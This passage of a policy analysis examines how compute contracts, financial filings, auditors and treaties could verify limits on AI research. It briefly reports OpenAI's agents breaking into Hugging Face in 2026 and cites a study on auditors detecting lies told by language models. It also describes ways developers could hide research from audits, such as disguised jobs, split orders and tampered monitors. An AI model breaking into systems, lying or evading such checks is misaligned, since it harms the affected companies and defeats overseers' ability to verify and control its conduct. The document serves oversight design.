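The terms for leaving a contract are also informative, because a company that expected to need fewer chips would want more contracts it could end on short notice. Tom's Hardware lists these terms for Anthropic's nine largest named deals. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. It can end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027.

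A developer could place the same firm orders to serve more customers or to race its competitors. But the minimum payments in those orders would make a full pause expensive, since the developer would be paying for idle chips. An auditor could therefore check whether the contracts let the developer reduce an order if a regulator imposes a limit.

A lot of spending also falls outside long-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. The research firm Sacra puts the company's total compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter at $9.863 billion, so an auditor who read only the long-term contracts would have foreseen about half of it.

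In its prospectus, a company must also warn investors about risks, and some of those warnings bear directly on the pace of research. Rijo found that Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 included new language about internal estimates that invoices and meter readings would not have revealed. The estimates suggest that the company may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

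### Who checks the records now

| Record | Who checks it already | Does it separate research from customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | The financial auditor of whichever company owns the chips | No |
| Chip purchase orders | The buyer's and seller's auditors, mostly as part of larger totals | No |
| Cloud commitments | The developer's auditor, once a year | No |
| R&D expense | The developer's auditor, once a year | Partly |
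| Pay | The developer's auditor and the tax authorities | Only if staff records do |
| Financing terms | Lenders, investors and their advisers | No |

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, most of this spending appears in their cloud providers' accounts, mixed with spending for other customers. Companies that own their chips don't separate spending on AI development much better. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital expenditure that year would go to its core business rather than generative AI. That business includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements, which also run on AI chips. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $16.76 billion for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. Most of this seems to be shared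 AI research, but it also includes legal, personnel and philanthropic costs.

R&D expense is an unreliable measure of research capacity because it covers different things at different companies. At Anthropic, it is mostly compute and includes the company's everyday use of its own models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about $19 billion of R&D expense in 2025, of which only about $8 billion was for compute. An auditor who treated all $19 billion as compute would overestimate OpenAI's research capacity more than twofold.

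Payroll records could show a company hiring more researchers, though many staff work on both research and products. Outsiders can't see even total staff costs at some companies. Epoch AI divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into categories, but it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company has pushed its listing to 2027. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) recounts that the journalist Ed Zitron revealed OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, so Microsoft's invoices would be a good place for an auditor to start.

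### How OpenAI's spending divided in 2024

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading its research costs over "multiple years", so the true research outlay was larger. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. Training and research together then made up $5 billion of the $6.8 billion total, so R&D's share was 74 percent.

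The choice of two years has only a modest effect on the R&D share. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the outlay would have been $3 billion and the R&D share 77 percent. Without any spreading, the share would have been 69 percent. The source of the figures is a larger weakness. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

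OpenAI spent only a small part of the $5 billion training the models it released. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, one of the largest, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These figures imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. Epoch AI later found that final runs were also a minority of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. An audit that added up the cost of each released model would miss most of the research at all three companies.

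### From dollars to chips and megawatts

An auditor can check a declared fleet by working out how many chips the company's spending could have rented:

H100-equivalents = spending × share that pays for chip time ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours in the period)

Anthropic's third-quarter spending is $9.863 billion over 2,208 hours. The price is less certain. Epoch AI's documentation cites an August 2025 survey in which three-year rentals cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. Anthropic says that short-term compute costs significantly more than this kind of contract but gives no price, so the short-term prices below are assumptions. The share of spending that pays for chip time is also an assumption, since the bill may include other infrastructure. The power estimates use Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, when each megawatt powered 747 to 1,019 H100-equivalents.

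| | Fewest chips | Middle case | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that pays for chip time | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Hourly price, long-term contracts | $1.60 | $1.40 | $1.20 |
| Hourly price, short-term contracts | $4.00 | $2.50 | $1.60 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.55 million | 2.23 million | 3.25 million |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1,019 | 865 | 747 |
| Power for the computers | 1.5 GW | 2.6 GW | 4.4 GW |

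The highest chip count is about twice the lowest, and the gap of 1.7 million chips is larger than Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Public accounts could therefore expose a false declaration only if it were very large. An auditor who had the contracts could do much better, because contracts state the price and usually the kind of chip. The power figures are probably somewhat too high, since chips added in 2026 should do more work per watt.

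The price also affects how fast the fleet seems to be growing. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 78 percent between the second and third quarters. If it paid the long-term price throughout the second quarter, the middle case implies that its number of chips grew by only about 36 percent and that the rest of the rise came from paying more per chip.

The auditor also has to know whether a payment is for renting chips or buying them. With $9.863 billion, a developer could rent 2.23 million H100s for three months but buy only about 330,000, at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume.

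Epoch AI has tested this conversion against estimates based on power capacity, with mixed results. It estimated OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 from cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's total spending reflects the average fleet, which was smaller than the year-end fleet because OpenAI was growing quickly. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached about $24 billion a year by December 2025. Epoch AI's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million it calculated from OpenAI's power capacity. But for the end of 2024, the spending estimate was about a third higher than the one based on power.

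The spending and capacity figures disagree more for Anthropic. Press reports put its cloud spending in 2025 at $6.8 billion, or 42 percent of OpenAI's. Yet an OpenAI memo to investors estimated Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, later put Anthropic's spending on computing capacity at $7.3 billion, which narrows the gap only slightly. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or used a different accounting method. The memo may also be wrong, since OpenAI was estimating a rival's capacity. An auditor would want to resolve a mismatch of this size before trusting either figure.

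### Cost thresholds and what counts as a cost

Some laws cover developers based on the cost of developing a model. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a main threshold for new models and a second for further work on models it already covered. Without the second threshold, a developer could have made a covered model much more capable without triggering a new review.

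A cost threshold loosens as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a law covers models that cost more than $100 million. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the hourly price of an H100 rented for a year fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. At $3, $100 million pays for about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips run at 40 percent of top speed. At $2.20, it pays for 6.5 × 10²⁵, so a developer could do about a third more training without being covered by the law.

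In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier propose seven principles for counting both cost and compute:

1. Count everything the project used, including abandoned training runs and any other models it trained along the way.
2. Leave out the cost of free, openly available resources that others made.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
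4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly.

The main dispute is over the first principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published guidelines that would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. Casper and his co-authors object that developers could then move costs into the exempt categories. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million. That figure did not include the cost of training R1, a stronger DeepSeek model whose outputs V3 had learned from.

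A made-up project shows how much such a loophole could hide from a $100 million threshold:

| Item | Cost | Final run only | Seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a "teacher" model | $200 million | – | $200 million |
| Generating training data | $15 million | – | $15 million |
| Abandoned runs | $20 million | – | $20 million |
| Final training run | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
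| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | $10 million | – | – |
| **Total** | **$305 million** | **$60 million** | **$295 million** |

The second principle could create another loophole. If the developer first released the teacher model for anyone to download, it could call the teacher a free resource and reduce its count to $95 million, just below the threshold. Casper and his co-authors therefore suggest that a developer should still count resources it released itself within a set period, such as the previous six months.

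Separate thresholds for spending and compute also guard against developers switching between kinds of data to avoid an audit. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while AI-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer that switched to stay below one threshold would therefore move closer to the other.

These principles suit a rule about individual models better than a limit on a whole company. They don't count pay or hardware purchases, so the total would not match the R&D expense in the company's accounts. Basic research is also hard to assign to one model, as Casper and his co-authors acknowledge. A company-wide cap avoids that problem because it counts the research once, whichever model benefits.

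### Controls on capital itself

VCAD, the most detailed scheme for pacing within one country, audits compute rather than capital. But several controls on capital already exist for other purposes, and a regulator could adapt them.

Disclosure to investors is the most developed way to check capital spending and contracts. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must publish audited annual accounts and describe its major contracts, and it faces liability for false statements. The rules don't require it to say how it divides its compute among different uses. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also collect confidential data on the capital share of AI R&D spending. If AI systems took over work from researchers, this share should rise as companies spent more on chips relative to pay. But higher prices for renting compute would also raise the share, even if AI had taken over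 no work. By Epoch AI's figures, compute made up about 42 percent of OpenAI's R&D expense in 2025.

Lenders could add their own conditions through covenants, which are promises a borrower makes as part of a loan, such as keeping its debts below a certain level. A pacing covenant could require a developer to report its compute allocation, or to stop ordering chips for research once it passes a capability threshold. This would be a new use of covenants, and it might not cost lenders much, since the revenue that repays their loans comes from chips that serve customers. But the lender and developer could agree to waive the covenant, so a regulator could not rely on it if the lender had no interest in enforcing it.

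So far, large purchases are reported mainly under export controls, such as the licence rule for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A domestic version could require developers to report every compute contract above a set value when they sign it. A threshold of $10 billion would catch all nine deals that Tom's Hardware lists for Anthropic. The threshold would have to apply to the combined value of related contracts, or a developer could avoid reporting by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

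Governments also restrict cross-border investment. The United States can block foreign investments in American companies on national security grounds, and a Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars some American investments in Chinese AI developers. These rules depend on who is investing and in what technology. To use them to pace AI development, officials would have to make approval depend on how the developer uses its compute.

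A limit on total spending would be simpler to write, but it would treat companies unequally. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind may pay less than $1 per H100-equivalent per hour, because Google designs many of its own chips and DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. At $1 per hour, $1 billion pays for about 114,000 H100-equivalents for a year, while a company that rents at $2.50 would get about 46,000.

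### Where the money trail misleads

AI developers can easily move money and chips between uses. Anthropic bought its short-term compute because customers wanted more than it could supply, according to Hindustan Times. The purchase may also have let Anthropic keep other chips for research that it would otherwise have had to use for customers. Since the company runs all its compute as one pool, an auditor can't assign the $5 billion to either use from the invoices alone.

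Spending to serve customers can also support another developer's research. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic traces 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms of service. These probably include other AI companies training their models on Claude's answers. That share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in nine-month revenue. Anthropic records the compute behind those sales as a cost of serving customers.

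Accounts also arrive late. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that under US securities rules, Anthropic's June 30 accounts would generally have stayed current until November 13. Between those dates, a company could have published nine fortnightly compute reports. The third-quarter figures came sooner, on November 2, but were unaudited. The table of contractual obligations had been blank in the first confidential filing, five amendments and the public version of October 26.

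Even up-to-date totals can differ because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two estimates of Anthropic's commitments. Reuters reported at least $518 billion from an earlier confidential prospectus, while MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion in the public one, including spending that may never happen. The November 2 amendment gave $895.4 billion and left out another $150 billion to $175 billion in deals with no fixed price. Someone who compared the $518 billion with the $895.4 billion could conclude that Anthropic had nearly doubled its plans in five weeks. A disclosure rule would have to require companies to list firm minimums, upper limits and estimates separately.

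Leases and loans make it harder to attribute chips to a company. Anthropic's largest contract is a set of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, worth about $161 billion in rent. Anthropic's figure for minimum purchase commitments excludes these leases, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI reports that institutional investors lend the money for such equipment up front, while Broadcom and Google make Anthropic's future payments more dependable. The lender, the guarantor and the user of the chips can be three different companies, so an auditor has to trace the contracts to find the user.

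Some suppliers of computing power also own shares in the developers they supply. Amazon and Google, for example, invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Such a supplier could charge a developer a low price and expect to profit from its shares instead. An auditor who estimated the developer's chips from its spending would then underestimate how many it had.

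Two companies may record the same kind of business differently. When cloud providers sell access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts all the revenue. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and counted only 20 percent of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the choice between these methods could change a developer's apparent compute by 10 to 25 percent.

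An auditor can catch some of these problems by reading the other party's records. The investment platform Augment notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that a competitor's prospectus revealed Anthropic's largest known contract while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful part of its revenue through cloud providers. To hide a purchase completely, a developer would need its supplier to falsify records too.

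This check fails when no sale takes place. Google does not sell chip time to DeepMind the way Microsoft sells it to OpenAI, so outsiders have to guess DeepMind's share of Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates it at 32 to 67 percent. A government could likewise give a secret project chips, land and electricity, or pay for them from a classified budget, and would have no shareholders to inform. If the chips came from abroad, the foreign seller's accounts might still show the sale. If the country made its own, an outside verifier would probably learn more from satellite images and power use than from financial records.

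## Who audits, with what access, and what follows a violation

Auditing requires access to a developer's chips, logs and contracts, the expertise to understand them, and a way to penalize dishonesty. Within one country, the government can use the law to grant access and impose penalties. No authority can do the same between rival governments, and the operator being inspected may itself be a government.

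### Candidate auditors within one country

The AI Futures Project lists several possible auditors, including a government agency, government-certified independent organisations and staff from competing companies. Cloud providers are another option because they already record which customer uses which chips.

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private audit firm | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Strong on accounts and contracts, usually weaker on AI research | Only what a contract or law provides |
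| Government agency | Independent of the developer, but open to political pressure | Has to compete with AI companies for staff | Strongest, though it may need a new law |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Depends on who pays, and may weaken through daily contact with staff | Strong on AI research | Lasts as long as the company lets them stay, unless a law protects them |
| Cloud provider | Weak, since some providers own shares in developers and compete with them | Strong on chip use, weak on the purpose of the work | Can cut off service, but only on its own chips |
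| Competitors' staff | Independent, but with a reason to find fault | Strongest on AI research | None of their own |

Competitors' staff would probably be the quickest to recognise a disguised research project, but they would also learn their rival's methods. A cloud provider could do a narrower check without learning much. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at its data or code, and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. But a customer could spread its work over several providers, and Google, as a cloud provider, would be reporting on its own AI developer.

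No candidate has all three qualities, so a workable system would probably combine candidates. A government could certify private auditors, much as governments now approve ship classification societies and college accreditors, and give the auditors a legal right to the records. The AI Futures Project thinks that creating an agency with the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress.

### Four levels of assurance

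*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions. The scheme covers misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, but not the pace of research. However, it requires auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and how the company allocates it, so it can be applied to an audit of resources.

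| Level | Length | Evidence about compute | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | Unreported systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Allocation records and samples of training logs | Unreported training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
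| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed compute accounts and continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, signed records from chips and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-2, an auditor would get the records needed to check a company's compute allocation report. But the auditor would have to assume that the company was not actively deceiving them, and could not rule out unreported training runs. Verifying a cap on research's share of compute therefore requires at least AAL-3, where auditors could conclude that the company had made no hidden run above an agreed size. They would still have to assume that their monitoring equipment worked and that at least one auditor was honest and competent.

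AAL-4 drops those assumptions. Several teams, chosen separately and sharing no tools or suppliers, would inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice. They would destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes, and specialists would attack the verification equipment to find its weaknesses. Whistleblowers could earn bounties for reporting unaccounted-for compute. Governments would probably have to take part, because some of the information would be secret and the findings would need official backing.

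Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic because that level depends on signed records from chips, and researchers broke several such schemes in 2026.

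The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle at the lower levels. An audit costing $5 million a year would add about 0.01 percent to Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate. The estimates for AAL-4 probably leave out most of the equipment. A sealed facility for re-running work would cost $30 million for 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, even at the most ambitious target of 1 percent of the hardware's price.

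A narrow audit can also mislead even when its findings are correct. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who find a company's main product well controlled but never look at a riskier model that staff use internally. An audit of a single data centre would have the same flaw if the company did its research at another.

### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors want more access than companies want to give them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what auditors gain from seeing inside a model, asking it more questions, and having more computing power of their own. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave each a different combination of the three.

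The value of each depended on the task. In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 points, whereas a larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10 points. The model's answers already contained the information the auditor needed, so the main limit was how many answers the auditor could collect and analyse.

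In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes responded to the auditor's question with the model's answer to a different one, chosen to look plausible. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many questions they asked. Their results improved once they could see the model's internal calculations.

In the third task, the auditor looked for lies told by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The score was the chance that the auditor would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no view inside the model, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. Deeper layers added little. Even with the most data and full access, the average score fell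 from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on.

None of these tests used chip logs, and the first two used very small models, so they are only a rough guide to an audit of resources. The second task is the closest match, because a company could give its auditor plausible records of the wrong job. More records of the same kind would not expose this, but giving the auditor the right to choose a job and inspect its code might. The drop on unfamiliar lies is a reason to be cautious about AI classifiers that sort research into categories, since a company could invent a disguise the classifier had never seen.

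Auditors have often had much less access than this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. At Anthropic, according to the AI Futures Project, METR has had employee-like access to company systems. Without a law that sets a minimum, each company can decide how much access to allow.

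### Trade secrets and capture

An audit of resources can begin with chip counts, electricity readings and total chip-hours, which show a company's size and perhaps its plans but reveal little about its methods. The company exposes its most valuable secrets when the auditor has to decide whether a project counts as capabilities research, because that requires reading code and talking to researchers. A rule that requires fewer of these decisions, such as a complete pause, therefore exposes fewer secrets.

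Companies planning a merger often share confidential records through a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice for audits and dividing the work among people who each see only one part. An auditor could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises and would face legal liability for leaks. If the company still refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence.

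Capture is harder to prevent. An auditor is captured when it starts to serve the company it is supposed to check, often because the company pays it. This is more likely when there are only a few frontier developers, because a specialist firm could lose much of its income by upsetting one of them. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. From AAL-3 upwards, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

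Public agencies can be captured too. A president who wants faster progress could tell an agency to ignore a breach, and one who dislikes a company could order repeated inspections of it.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that auditors don't see. The AI Futures Project thinks that employee interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify a compute allocation if the government imposed harsh penalties, though it would prefer to have auditors inside the company too. Moving a large share of a fleet to secret research would probably involve many engineers, any of whom could report it. A small project with a few trusted researchers and many AI agents would be less likely to leak.

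Existing whistleblower protections are poorly suited to these audits. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed an unreported cluster, or an accountant who found a misleading invoice, would probably not qualify. General whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise about its compute may not have broken any law.

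### What binds developers now

The most prominent commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. National Law Review describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. The one-page document doesn't define who qualifies as independent, specify what an auditor must test, or require companies to publish the results. No agency supervises the accord, and companies face no penalty for breaching it.

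A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticises the pact's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The pact states what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, and nobody can prove that a company has broken such a statement. The firmer word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

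On December 3, officials and companies agreed on dates that make the accord somewhat easier to check. According to CNA, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the January date. All these milestones concern how models behave, so a company could meet every one while doubling its research compute.

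The government's next step may depend on the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on October 4. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by about February 1, 2027.

Anthropic also committed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture as one example, and an October Reuters report about a dispute over how much such reviews would make public. They describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to an audit of resources because the company plans to have the evaluators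 monitor measures like its published compute shares, though Anthropic could end the arrangement.

State laws are binding, but neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit of compute, electricity or spending. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it forbids materially false statements about how they follow the framework. Its definition of an incident is narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported, because the law covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours.

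The European Union's AI Act comes closer to such an audit by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used for training and the model's known or estimated energy use. Regulators can demand these records. But developers supply the figures themselves, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking reported training compute or making sure that developers have reported every relevant run. The Act's requirements also apply to individual models, so the records would not show how a company divides its whole computing fleet.

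| Instrument | Force | Outside audit | Compute, energy or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes, of model controls | No |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Voluntary | Yes, on terms the company agrees | Anthropic plans to include compute shares |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law from January 2027 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Law | Regulators can evaluate models | Training compute and energy documented, not routinely audited |
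| US securities rules | Law for companies that sell shares to the public | Yes, of annual accounts | Spending, but not by use of compute |

The United States briefly came closer to a compute register. An executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters that had fast enough network links and could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at top speed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody tested whether the reports were accurate when a company had reason to mislead. In July 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Goyal and colleagues cite for its proposed audits of frontier developers.

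### Penalties for a company

The state fines are small compared with what developers spend. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which would pay for about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate. RAISE allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, or about 40 minutes of that compute.

The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for giving regulators incorrect information, such as a false figure for training compute. For Anthropic, 3 percent of revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. A false statement in a share prospectus can also lead to lawsuits from investors. Neither set of rules covers a misleading voluntary report about research compute unless the company repeats it to investors or regulators.

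A pacing law could punish violators by restricting how they use their compute. The AI Futures Project proposes a customer floor of 100 percent as a temporary measure for the whole industry, but a regulator could impose one on a single offender for a fixed period. The company would keep its revenue but lose the research time it had gained by cheating. The government could act quickly, since the group thinks a simple pause needs almost no preparation.

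Smaller problems would call for milder responses. If the auditor found an unexplained gap in the logs, it could first take more samples and require a correction. Forged records would give it reason to distrust every earlier report from the same company. The law would have to distinguish errors from forgery beforehand, or officials could decide which label to apply based on whether they liked the company.

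### When the operator is a government

A government can evade an audit in ways a company probably can't. It can alter chips during manufacture, guard a secret site with soldiers and imprison a whistleblower. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by the law should be enough for American companies. It thinks a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres to defeat software checks, but an agreement between states would have to assume that one side might.

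Foreign inspectors also pose a risk to the country they inspect. A Chinese engineer with an employee's access to an American developer could learn its research methods and find weaknesses in its security, as could an American engineer at a Chinese developer. The two governments would therefore have to agree on who may inspect, whereas the US government could choose its domestic auditors on its own.

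Baker and colleagues propose combining largely independent checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once, while trying to protect each side's secrets. They address how to detect a breach but leave open which rules states should adopt.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published by MIRI in November 2025, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The coalition would also prohibit research that moves AI closer to superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That could include better methods of training a model across many small sites, which would help a violator hide. A ban on research requires more intrusive inspections than a limit on training runs, because a few people with a small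 cluster can do research. The paper argues that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but accepts that the political will does not yet exist.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, goes furthest in giving up secrecy because it would make all AI research public. Foreign inspectors would then learn nothing from seeing an algorithm that its owner had not already published. The AI Futures Project says this also makes verification easier and discourages capabilities research. The United States might lose more than China because its companies are ahead, though it would lose less if China could steal the algorithms anyway.

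Ansari describes a plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such an agency could inspect, but it would struggle to punish the countries that matter most, the United States and China. The IAEA refers serious breaches to the United Nations Security Council, where either country can veto any penalty.

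Each side would therefore have to rely mainly on its own response. It could return to full speed, which would remove the other side's gain but bring back the race the agreement was meant to prevent. It could also restrict trade in chips, though this would affect a country less if it made its own. Plan A also has a mechanism for destroying compute if the deal collapses, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". But this threat gives both governments a reason to fear a false accusation, and a country that expected the deal to fail might try to save its chips first.

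### Why chips might have to be switched off first

If the United States and China agreed tomorrow to stop training more capable models, each would need monitoring equipment to tell whether the other's running chips were serving customers or training a new model. The AI Futures Project suggests that without it, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs for a while.

Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is doing. At a busy 100-megawatt site, a 1 percent error in the power meter could hide 1,000 working chips. If the site were switched off, the same chips would add a megawatt to a reading close to zero. Inspectors could also seal the racks or disconnect the power supply, and would not need to see any code. They would still have to find undeclared sites, because shutting down the declared ones would not reveal them.

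A shutdown is simple, but hospitals, companies and governments that had come to depend on AI would lose much of it, and developers would lose the revenue that covers their contracts. A government might soon want to end an agreement that caused these losses, so a shutdown is more useful as a step toward another arrangement than as a lasting one.

How long the interim period lasts depends on which equipment is used. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters for counting a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Most chips could not stay off for that long, five and a half to eight years in total. Plan A would instead fit existing data centres with equipment that lets them serve customers but not train models. Operators could then turn chips back on at each site once engineers had installed the equipment there.

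Governments might avoid most of the shutdown if they developed and tested that equipment before an agreement, but they may have limited time. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical partly because so few companies make advanced chips, and warns that this concentration may weaken before the controls are ready.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to inspect each other. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also promise a direct channel for reporting incidents. The statements match closely, except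 that the U.S. version uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese version uses "AI".

In November, before travelling to China for another meeting between the two presidents, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the dialogue would cover in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up the incident channel. The list does not include mutual inspections or limits on compute.

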